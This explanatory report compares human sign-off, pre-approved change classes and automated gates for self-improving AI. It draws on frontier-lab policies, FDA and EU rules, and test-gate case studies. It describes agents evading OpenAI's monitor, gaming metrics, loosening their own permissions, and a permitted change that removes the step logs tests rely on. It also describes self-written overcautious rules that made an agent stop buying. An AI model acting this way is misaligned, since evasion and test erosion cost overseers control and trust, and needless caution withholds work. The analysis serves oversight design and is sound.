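Anthropic's position changed over three months. Its public risk report in August said AI had sped up progress, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version and considered it plausible that it had exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it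 plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

An estimate of 1.9 with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 can't show whether a company is above or below two. With data this inconclusive, Google's canary system would return NONE and alert a person. Anthropic's executives also had to use judgment, though the words "or expects" in the policy let them act before the data were conclusive. Similar evidence had already caused problems in May, when METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research, partly because it relied on a small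 staff survey.

### What a 14-day wait could reveal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes a legal limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement. A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. Anthropic is trying a shorter wait itself, of 14 days before it uses a new model to improve later ones, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

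The wait covers unreleased models, which a check before public release would miss. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes one that scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for the company's Mythos Preview. Such a model could do a great deal of work on its successor without ever being released.

Whether the wait is a soak period depends on what happens during it. A model that sits unused for two weeks reveals nothing. If staff use it for other work, and testers and outside evaluators study it, 14 days is plenty for common faults. OpenAI recognised its sycophantic model after two days. It is much less useful for faults that need particular conditions. If the conditions occur at random, the formula for latent defects gives these chances of encountering them:

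| Average time between occurrences | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week | 86% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 30 days | 37% | 86% | 95% |
| 100 days | 13% | 45% | 59% |
| A year | 4% | 15% | 22% |

Anthropic's own history suggests that two weeks is short. Complaints about its 2025 routing fault took 24 days to rise, and the fault that made Claude Code forget its reasoning was live for 15 days while customers were using the product.

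The bigger gap is that the model spends the 14 days on anything except the work Anthropic is holding it back from, so a longer wait wouldn't help. If the model tends to favour training changes that raise benchmark scores but make a model less honest, ordinary coding tasks would not show this, and the damage would appear in the next model, months later. Anthropic could test for this by giving the new model old research projects whose outcomes are known and discarding its output. That would show whether it reaches sensible conclusions on familiar problems, though not on new ones.

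The definition of a new model matters as well. Ten small upgrades could add up to a large one without any of them being "significantly" more capable, and a better harness can make an existing model more capable without new weights. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) forecasts that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, on the generous assumption that the rule covers every incremental improvement. The 14-day wait, kept up throughout, would delay it by about two weeks. Lifland stresses that such forecasts are very uncertain, but also sees value in practising the use of waiting periods.

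A fixed wait isn't human sign-off either, because the model starts work when the time runs out unless someone has to make a decision on day 14.

### OpenAI watches its training runs

OpenAI's published safeguards for training rely heavily on monitoring. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026), the company states that it monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. This matters because a model in reinforcement learning is already running code, using tools and looking for ways to score well, sometimes including ways its developers didn't intend.

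This coverage is recent. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes three weeks of tests by two researchers of the monitoring system as it stood in July. The system did not monitor reinforcement learning runs at all when the tests began, and the researchers found several ways for an agent to avoid it. The stated commitment still excludes less capable models, although they can also write training code. Monitoring also doesn't require a person to approve a run before it starts, so people depend on software to notice if the run goes wrong.

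The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks AI self-improvement as a risk with two levels. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. That level calls for stronger security. The "Critical" level means fully automated AI research. One sign would be models improving by a generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. At that level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had worked out adequate safeguards.

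A fivefold speed-up is a much higher threshold than Anthropic's doubling. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) has a level for progress "substantially" faster than historical rates but gives no number. METR's findings at Anthropic would therefore be judged differently under the three policies. All three policies' thresholds concern what a model can do or how fast progress is, so a company could stay below every one while merging thousands of changes to its training code without anyone reading them.

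### Which decisions need a person

| Developer | Merging code | Starting a training run | Deploying a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Executives describe engineers giving final sign-off | No public rule | A governance body must accept the safety case once a model reaches a risk threshold |
| Anthropic | People review some changes; no public rule for all | Executives delayed a large run; no public rule for small ones | Executives decide on release; a 14-day wait applies to capabilities research |
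| OpenAI | No public rule | Executives paused runs; software monitors reinforcement learning | The chief executive, or someone they designate, decides on release |

The best-documented decision is whether to release a model publicly. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, with advice from an internal safety group. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that in November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models altogether.

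It is less clear whether developers require human approval before deploying models internally. Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews in 2025 to large internal deployments of models that reach its thresholds for AI research. When OpenAI paused access to its long-running model, the company's own work slowed, according to an employee whom Mowshowitz quotes. The pause shows that people can and do intervene, but not that anyone had to approve the model before staff began using it.

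The evidence about training runs is similar. Anthropic moved pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better security for its weights and better alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay, and *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that Amodei may extend it if he isn't satisfied by January. OpenAI paused the training of Astra for two weeks and put a larger run on hold. Mowshowitz quotes a journalist's report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave "various degrees of misalignment" in unreleased models as the reason.

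These runs all used so much expensive hardware for so long that they could hardly have begun without an executive knowing. The many small experiments used to decide what goes into such a run could more easily begin without an executive's knowledge, and none of the three companies has published a rule that a person must approve each one.

Changes that will go into a large training run can continue while the run is postponed. Anthropic's smaller-scale research has continued during the delay, with Claude writing most of the code. Whoever approves the run in January will also be approving everything merged into the training code since November.

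## Approving each change, or a class of changes in advance

AI developers largely decide for themselves which changes need a person's approval, but makers of medical devices work under stricter law. In the United States, a company usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a device that contains AI, and needs it again before any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA reviews a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, which suits a hip implant better than software that its maker keeps retraining. To address this, the FDA lets makers get future changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

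### Permission for changes that don't exist yet

Congress wrote these plans, which are optional, into law in December 2022. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 360e–4*, a change needs no new application if it is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved. In the FDA's webinar on its *Final Guidance* (2025), agency staff confirmed that they do not review the modified device again if the maker has followed the plan.

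FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts, which the FDA's current version, from August 2025, keeps:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, how often changes will happen, and whether people or software will install them.
- The modification protocol explains where new data will come from, how the maker will retrain the model, which tests the result must pass, and how the update will reach users.
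- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how one change affects another, and what all of them do together.

The guidance isn't binding, but a maker that departs from an approved plan can end up with a device it may not legally sell.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the maker retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as it still detects real emergencies about as well as the original. If the retrained model can also predict emergencies, the maker needs a new submission before it can claim this ability, because the plan has no method for testing predictions.

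In another example, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings. The plan allows the retraining, but the maker has to judge the results against a different standard from the one in the protocol. That also requires a new submission, because the approved plan covers both the change and the test used to judge it.

The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest version. The law also uses a fixed reference version. Makers bring most devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* finds that 96% of the 1,614 AI device authorisations up to June 2026 took this route. If a maker changes a device under a plan, the changed version can't serve as the reference for a new device until the FDA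 has cleared it in a later submission. Otherwise, each device could be slightly worse than the one before it, and the FDA would not have examined the versions in between.

Under the guidance, if a change fails its tests, the maker must record the failure and hold the change back, but may test again if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan. Retesting is sensible if a test machine broke, but it also gives the maker a chance to explain away a bad result.

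### Fibresolve's second version

Fibresolve is software that examines chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024, together with a change plan. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If those details are missing, version 2 falls back on version 1. The maker did not need a new FDA submission for version 2.

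*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients. Version 2 identified 37 of the 83 patients who had the disease, up from 34, and correctly ruled it out in 191 of the other 217, up from 188. Differences this small could be due to chance, but the plan required only evidence that version 2 was not worse by ten percentage points or more and met the minimum standards set for version 1.

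Ten points is a generous margin. Version 1 found 41% of the patients with the disease, so a version that lost ten points would find about a quarter fewer of them. Comparing later versions with version 1 as well as with each other would at least stop such losses from adding up.

The company also tested version 2 on patients whose version 1 results it already knew, although none of them were in the training data. Reusing a test set once probably matters little, but an agent that tried a new change on the same 300 patients every day would gradually select changes that suited those patients, as the robot agents did with their ten test cases. The FDA asks makers how they will prevent this.

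Fibresolve shows that a plan can allow a fairly large change, since version 2 has a new kind of model and three new inputs. It's weaker evidence about self-modification, because people designed version 2. The maker's staff also co-wrote the study.

Few makers have used these plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, examined AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of the 794 devices (5.4%) had a plan, Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. For 28% of the plans, the public documents lacked at least one of four elements the researchers looked for, such as how the maker would notify users.

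### Devices that learn without waiting for anyone

Under a plan, the FDA no longer approves each change, but federal quality rules still require the device's maker to review and approve design changes and to record those approvals. So when people install the updates, someone at the company still signs off on each one.

The harder case is a device that retrains itself and installs the result, which the FDA calls continuous learning. When the agency published its guidance in December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices on the market were "locked", meaning they could not adapt in use. The FDA is willing to consider plans for automatic changes but notes that they add complexity. It suggests limiting how far the updates can go. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes that the FDA still asks makers, in its current guidance, to specify which changes are automatic.

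Other conditions restrict continuous learning. The plan should contain a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, so "learn whatever improves results" would be too vague. No change may give the device a new intended use. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission, so a device can't expand the set of changes it is allowed to make.

The 2024 guidance doesn't explain how a change that installs itself would meet the requirement for company approval. Perhaps the company would approve the retraining procedure and its limits, and the software would then make and install changes within them. In that case, first the FDA and then the company would approve a class of changes in advance.

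### Europe's exception for planned changes

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices and systems used in areas such as hiring, education and migration. Such a system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, it needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that was not planned for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

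As an exception, a change to a system that keeps learning does not count as a substantial modification if the provider (usually the company that developed the system) fixed it in advance and the first assessment covered it. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes such systems as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". European law therefore allows some changes that nobody approves individually.

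The EU AI Act is less specific than the FDA about what the advance description of changes must contain. Khan and Saeed (2026) point out in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description must be. Until there are official standards, they would treat retraining as a substantial modification if it changes clinically relevant performance recorded in the system's documents.

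Khan and Saeed apply this view to a chatbot that helps decide how urgently patients need care. They would require a new assessment if the company that supplies the underlying model retrained it and the chatbot started ranking patients differently, even if the chatbot's provider had changed nothing. An agent built on another company's model could likewise leave its approved class without making any changes to itself.

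The two regulatory systems also differ in who gives approval. The FDA is independent of the device's maker. In Europe, an outside body assesses many medical devices, but providers of most other high-risk AI systems assess their own. Such a provider could define the class of permitted changes, approve it and run the tests with no outsider involved.

Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override their outputs and stop them while they are in use, but it does not require a person to approve changes. This affects self-modification indirectly, because someone who learned a system's weaknesses in January may not recognise them in March if the system has changed itself every week. Article 15 addresses learning more directly, by requiring providers to reduce the risk that a system's biased outputs become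 the input for its later behaviour.

None of these high-risk requirements apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for many systems, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and delayed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The Act's general start date stayed at 2 August 2026, so provisions without their own date already apply (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026).

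High-risk systems already on the market before the new dates remain exempt until their design changes significantly, according to Modulos, a company that sells compliance software. Systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The exemption gives a company a reason to split one large change into several small ones. The airline's booking agent would normally fall outside the high-risk rules, so its owner would have to decide for itself which changes need approval.

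### The Beijing red line

Some leading AI researchers want a much stricter rule. Chinese and Western scientists proposed several red lines for AI at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024. One was that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers both exact copies and new systems with similar or greater abilities. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook.

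The statement is short and doesn't defend each line separately. Its general reason is that unsafe AI could cause catastrophe, even human extinction, and that the danger from misuse and loss of control grows as AI approaches or exceeds human intelligence. The argument for a line at self-improvement is probably that people can test and restrain a system less capable than they are, but if it can improve without them, it may become too capable for their tests to work before anyone has decided to allow that.

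Two words make the rule stronger than ordinary sign-off. "Able" means that a system breaks the rule if it can improve itself alone, even when it always asks first. "Assistance" means that a person must take part in the work. If a system can't finish an improvement without someone's help, a forgotten or forged approval doesn't let the change through.

But the statement doesn't define "improve". Read literally, the rule forbids Claude Code from saving a note about a user's preferences, as well as all the experiments in which agents kept their own rules. If it covers only the creation of new AI systems, it forbids much less. Anthropic found no fully autonomous work in the research it measured in August 2026, so people were still helping.

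The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a later appeal launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026. One of its examples was a ban on systems that can replicate or "significantly" improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. The word "significantly" narrows the ban and would exempt the saved note, but someone has to decide which improvements are significant. The example also drops the requirement for human assistance, so a person could authorise a change by pressing a button.

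### Three positions

| Position | Best argument for it | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every change | A person can object to a harm that nobody thought to test for, and the system can't get ahead of the people supervising it | Approval protects only if the person understands the change. Overloaded reviewers skim, and nobody can read a change to a model's weights |
| A person approves a class of changes | People can think carefully, once, about what may change and how to test it, before anyone is waiting for a release | People can describe only the changes they foresee, and much of the value of self-improvement lies in changes they don't |
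| Automated gates decide | Software checks every change at any hour, and can measure effects that a reader could not predict | Gates measure only what someone chose to measure, and many attempts at passing them will find the gaps |

These positions can be combined. At Fibresolve's maker, the regulator had approved a class of changes, tests checked the particular change, and the quality rules also required the company's own approval. The main disagreement is about which of these steps a company can safely drop.

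For changes to weights, dropping individual approval may be less of a loss than it seems, because a program can compare test results with a limit as well as a person can. But a person can also notice something odd that no limit covers, as OpenAI's testers did with the sycophantic model. This works only if the approver spends time using the new model and has the authority to stop it.

The main objection to class approval is weaker if the class is defined by effects instead of edits. "The agent may reorder the steps of a booking" describes an edit, so it allows harmful reorderings and forbids useful changes that nobody imagined. If the rule is instead "On 500 replayed bookings, no fare, refund or itinerary may change", it limits effects and would allow an improvement that nobody foresaw. The FDA's hospital monitor has a limit of this kind, on how many real emergencies it may miss. But a class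 defined by effects is only as good as the measurements, and automated gates have the same weakness. The airline could require both a list of permitted edits and a limit on their effects.

The strict position is strongest when changes are few and a mistake would be hard to reverse. A developer that trains a new frontier model a few times a year can have people study each model for weeks, but not each of the thousands of code changes that go into it. The Beijing wording is unclear about whether those changes count as separate improvements.

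### A permitted change that weakens the tests

Suppose the airline lets its agent reorder or combine the steps of a booking, as long as replayed bookings come out the same. The agent now searches for flights, selects them, checks them and pays, and the harness records each step. The agent then writes a change that shortens customers' wait by doing all four in a single call to the booking tool, which records only the finished booking. The change only combines steps, and every replayed booking comes out the same, so it is clearly within the class the airline approved.

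The harm appears when the airline tests the next change. With the old records, the airline could count near misses in a canary test, such as when the agent selected only one flight and added the other during the check. Suppose a later rule causes a near miss in one booking in 500 and a lost return flight in one in 10,000. A canary test of 3,000 bookings has a greater than 99% chance of including a near miss, but only a 26% chance of including a lost flight. Without the step records, the airline would need about 30,000 bookings for a 95% chance of seeing the fault.

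This change could get through under all three positions. A reviewer would see a faster booking and no failed tests, and would probably approve it. Automated gates would pass it for the same reason, and under advance approval, it would already belong to a permitted class.

A plan like the FDA's would offer some protection because it fixes the tests. If the protocol required a count of near misses, the airline could not complete the protocol for the next change, which would then need fresh approval, as in the ventilator example. But this protection would start only after the first change, and only if the protocol mentioned near misses. If the EU's rules applied to the airline, they might cover the first change. High-risk systems must keep logs, so removing required records would affect compliance and count as a substantial modification. But a log of finished bookings might be enough to comply.

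The airline could instead approve the class on the condition that its tests can still find faults after each change. It would plant the same 20 known faults in the old and new versions, without letting the agent see or choose them, and run its usual tests on both. If the tests found 19 faults in the old version and 12 in the new one, the change would go to a person, even if every ordinary booking was correct. Davidovich and Chamley suggest a similar check for canary tests, using a version with a deliberate fault. The airline's check can't show whether the tests would still find kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant, so the airline should also require approval for any change to what the system records.

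In this case, the person might easily solve the problem by having the booking tool record all four steps itself, which would keep the near misses visible and the bookings fast.

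## Which automated checks catch which faults

Some faults would still reach customers even if the airline sent its agent's changes through every gate in the release sequence, because no gate catches every kind of fault. Sorting the earlier cases by fault and gate shows where each gate helps and where there is no evidence.

In the table, "regression tests" means any fixed set of prepared tasks. Protected-case replay has its own column because it rejects a change that damages even one task, whatever the total score. In the rollback column, "catches" means that rollback ended the harm, since it cannot detect faults. A dagger (†) marks a judgment about what a gate would have done in a case where nobody used it. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) supplies most of the evidence on proof and permissions, from a small demonstration that its only author also graded.

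| Fault | Input validation | Regression tests | Protected-case replay | Proof | Canary | Soak period | Rollback | Human sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed input | Sometimes: CrowdStrike, Cloudflare | Misses: CrowdStrike | No case | No case | Catches: Cloudflare† | Catches: CrowdStrike† | Sometimes: CrowdStrike, Cloudflare | Misses: CrowdStrike† |
| Crash under normal load | No case | Sometimes: Darwin Gödel Machine | No case | No case | Catches: Google | No case | Catches: Azure 2025 | Misses: Cloudflare, December† |
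| Defect under rare load or conditions | Misses: AWS | Misses: Microsoft 365 | No case | No case | Misses: Knight | Misses: Microsoft 365 | Misses: Knight | Misses: AWS† |
| Slow loss of quality | No case | Sometimes: Claude Code | No case | No case | Misses: ChatGPT | Sometimes: OpenAI's long-running model | Catches: ChatGPT | Sometimes: ChatGPT |
| Damage to a neighbouring ability | No case | Sometimes: Huxley-Gödel Machine | Sometimes: Tayebati and colleagues | No case | No case | No case | No case | Misses: calendar agent† |
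| Gaming of the metric | No case | Sometimes: Soni | No case | Sometimes: Soni | Misses: ChatGPT | No case | Catches: ChatGPT | Sometimes: Darwin Gödel Machine† |
| Decline from accumulated changes | No case | Sometimes: Wei and colleagues | Misses: Tayebati and colleagues | No case | No case | No case | Sometimes: Zhou and colleagues | No case |
| Loosened permissions | Catches: Soni | Sometimes: *When Should Agents Remember?* | No case | Sometimes: Soni | No case | No case | No case | No case |
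| Irreversible outside effects | Catches: Cloudflare, February† | Misses: Cloudflare, February | No case | Sometimes: Soni | Misses: Knight | No case | Misses: Knight | Sometimes: Cloudflare, February |

Of the 72 cells, 31 have no case and only eight are marked "catches". Three faults have no reliable gate: defects that need rare conditions, damage to neighbouring abilities, and decline from accumulated changes. For these, the airline also needs limits on what the agent can do, such as a cap on refunds.

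### What the human column leaves out

Human sign-off never gets a "catches" rating, which makes it look worse than it is. When a reviewer stops a bad change, nobody writes a postmortem, so published cases mostly show the faults that reviewers missed. The same bias affects the other gates, though Google did look for outages that its canary tests had prevented.

Some faults are hard to spot by reading. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026) looks for self-written rules that made agents perform worse. In one group of tasks, the harmful rules required the agent to submit an answer when it finished, even if the task didn't call for one. A reviewer could easily mistake that for good practice. With two of the models tested, the system itself labeled most of the harmful rules as helpful.

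The system wrote these rules when it knew only whether the agent had passed or failed, but wrote none when it could see which tests had failed. More detailed feedback therefore helps an agent write better rules. It also makes the tests easier to game, so the airline should keep some tests hidden.

### A canary may favour looser permissions

None of the cases includes a canary test of an agent that loosened its own permissions, but such a change would probably do well in one. An agent that skips a check finishes sooner and refuses fewer requests, and most customers aren't trying to exploit it.

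*When Should Agents Remember?* describes a rule of this kind, in which the agent proposed to follow a tool's suggestions without rechecking the user's instructions or the system's constraints. The rule helped on several of the tasks it was meant for, but the gate rejected it because it failed 5 of 16 probes, which included decoys and planted malicious instructions. The airline should therefore test permissions with deliberate attacks before a canary release, because a few hours of ordinary traffic may not contain any.

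### Gates that miss the same faults

CrowdStrike's bad file went through several checks, but none of them ran the sensor with a specific value in the 21st field. Another check with the same gap would also have missed the fault.

Two automated checks that each miss 10% of faults will let through only 1% of faults (0.10 × 0.10) if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss the same faults. The difference grows with the number of checks. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together only once in ten billion times. That figure requires ten techniques that fail independently, and if the ten always failed together, they would fail one time in ten.

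Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured where real gates fall between these extremes. The gates decided whether an AI agent could take an action, such as deleting a database. Some were AI judges, and another was a set of 174 fixed rules that looked for dangerous patterns in the text of the action. The test included 560 actions that the gates should have blocked.

| Pair of gates | Missed by each | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
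|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang measures the value of a second gate by calculating how many independent gates would do equally well. For the two judges, solving 0.105ⁿ = 0.052 gives n ≈ 1.3, so the second judge adds about a third as much protection as an independent gate would. The fixed rules add about as much as an independent gate, even though they miss more actions than the judge does.

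A check's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to what it adds to other checks. Yang extended the fixed rules with patterns for cloud services, which cut the rules' misses by a fifth, but the extra patterns caught nothing that panels of three AI judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the dangerous actions but caught a few that the judges had missed.

These results come from actions that people and AI models wrote for testing, with no attacker adapting to the gates. The fixed rules also had an advantage because their developers had tuned them on some of the same cases. On outside cases, the rules missed more than half of the dangerous actions, and their misses overlapped more with the judges'. Yang also couldn't separate flaws that the judges share from actions that would be hard for anyone to judge, but in either case a company gets less protection than it expects.

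Voting has a similar problem. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Taking the majority answer from five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

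People share blind spots too. Ron and colleagues based their experiment on one from 1986, in which 27 programmers at two universities worked separately, yet their programs failed on many of the same inputs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) explains that people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places, and argues that the problem is worse when similar AI models build, defend and test the same software. Redundancy can still be worthwhile. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs had no failures under majority voting.

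The overlap is especially damaging when an AI writes both a change and its tests. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models write tests for faulty programs. Tests written after the faulty code caught 14% of the faults, while tests written independently caught 25%. The researchers excluded the easiest faults, which partly explains why both figures are low. Asking the models to reason step by step made no difference. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only about 3% of the tests that models wrote from faulty code failed on that code and passed on the corrected version. Many of the others treated the faulty behaviour as correct.

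The airline can avoid some of this by writing the tests for a new booking rule from its own policy before the agent drafts the rule. Soni requires every feature to have acceptance tests before it can go in.

The airline could find overlapping gates by running the same planted faults through all of them and recording which gates catch each fault. If two gates each miss 10 faults out of 100, and 9 of those are the same, the second gate catches only one fault that the first misses. It may not be worth keeping, because every gate also rejects some good changes.

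### Proof as a gate

A test covers only the cases that someone runs, whereas a proof can cover every case that fits a description. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposes the Gödel machine, a program that would use proof as its only check on changes to itself. The program is given axioms that describe its hardware, code, environment and goal. While it works on its task, it also searches for a rewrite of its code and a proof that making the rewrite now would serve the goal better than leaving the code alone. If it left the code alone, it could still find a better rewrite later, so the proof also has to show that waiting isn't worthwhile. Once the program has a proof, it makes the change, which may replace the part that searches for proofs.

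The machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove, however good it is. To prove that the round-trip rule will leave fewer customers without a return flight, the airline would also need axioms that describe mathematically how customers phrase their requests and how the language model responds. If those axioms are wrong, the machine can approve a bad rule even when the proof has no errors.

Another difficulty arises if the successor will also approve its own changes by proof. Before accepting it, the current system has to show that whatever the successor proves will be true. If both use the same axioms and rules, the current system has to prove that its own reasoning is sound, and a result in logic called Löb's theorem is an obstacle to this. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains the theorem in terms of trust. If a system can prove "if I can prove this statement,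 then it is true", it can already prove the statement itself. If it could prove that conditional for every statement, it could prove every statement, including false ones, so its approvals would be worthless.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show how an agent can go wrong by assuming that its future proofs are true. In their example, an agent's only goal is that someone eventually presses a button, and it can press the button now or wait. If it waits, at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. Because it assumes that proof will be true, it can conclude that waiting is fine. The same argument works at every step, so the agent never presses the button.

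Without that assumption, the agent can't justify even an obviously safe rewrite that leaves its proof system unchanged. One solution is to start with axioms strong enough to prove that a slightly weaker set is sound, which can do the same for a still weaker set. An agent that starts seven levels up can rewrite itself only seven times. Fallenstein and Soares also describe an endless sequence of axiom sets, but it works only for certain properties, such as the absence of a catastrophe up to any given time.

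Later work looks for other ways around the obstacle. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes logics that avoid it by changing the usual assumptions about knowledge and belief. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, note that it doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and sketch some basic results for them. But Fallenstein and Soares report that one earlier system that reasoned with probabilities had the button problem in almost the same form.

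A company can avoid much of the problem by keeping the proof checker outside the part that changes. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers a similar restriction on which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. If no version of the airline's agent can alter the checker, each change needs a proof only about that change, not a proof that the next agent's future proofs will be sound. However, this also prevents the agent from improving the checker.

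In Soni's demonstration, an action needs a single-use token, which a control program issues only after approving that action. Software examined all 291 states that a simplified model of the system can reach and found none in which an action went ahead without a token. Soni also deliberately broke the simplified model to confirm that the software could find a violation, which it did in four steps. A separate check of all 72 possible inputs to the gate for self-improvements confirmed that the gate relies on verified results, not on the AI model's confidence in itself. In a live run, the gate rejected a change that had only made the AI model more confident.

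These guarantees apply to simplified models, not to all of the running code, although Soni replays records of the system's actions to look for differences between the models and the code. They also leave out the learned part that scores how risky an action is. The airline could use this method to show that its refund process never pays without an approval code, but not that the agent approves the right refunds.

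Checking every possible state is still useful for faults that ordinary tests rarely trigger. The AWS outage happened because two programs acted in an unlucky order. Software that tried every order would have found the fault, provided the model included the clean-up process and a very slow program.

### Tightening alone, loosening with a person

A program can often tell whether a change to a permission tightens or loosens it, which is much easier than judging whether a change to an agent's instructions improves them. If the agent can issue refunds of up to $200, a limit of $150 is tighter and a limit of $250 is looser. Soni uses this distinction in a one-way rule that lets the system tighten its own policy without asking anyone but requires a person to approve any loosening.

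Software compares the old and new policies to classify each change, regardless of how the system describes it. The system can propose changes only to policy rules, such as thresholds and blocked actions, so it can't propose changes to the tests used to evaluate it. Even a change that tightens the policy has to pass those tests, and the software drops any proposal whose measured effects don't match the system's prediction.

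In the demonstration, the system lowered its threshold for notifying a person from a risk score of 0.80 to 0.59 after some near misses. The change passed the tests and took effect without anyone's approval. This single change in one author's system shows that the rule can work, but not how the system would behave after months of tightening.

The rule uses people's time well, because they review only changes that give the system more power. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, argues that permissions should be mandatory checks, so that better performance can never offset a violation. Lonkar also advises against relying on a learned classifier alone where a violation would be unacceptable. But the one-way rule depends on a person recognising when a loosening goes too far, and no case in the table shows how reliably people do this.

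Tightening can also do harm. If risk scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.59 would raise the share of actions that trigger a notice from 20% to 41%, and the people who receive the notices would have about half as much time for each. In an online shopping test in *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, the harmful rules made the agent recheck a product or abandon it, which may look cautious. With one set of these rules in force, the agent bought less often, although its job was to buy.

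The airline could have similar problems. A lower spending limit might stop the agent from rebooking a passenger stranded at midnight. Giving up access to completed bookings would count as tightening, but the agent could then no longer check that both flights were there. Someone could also stage suspicious requests to make the agent restrict itself until it was useless.

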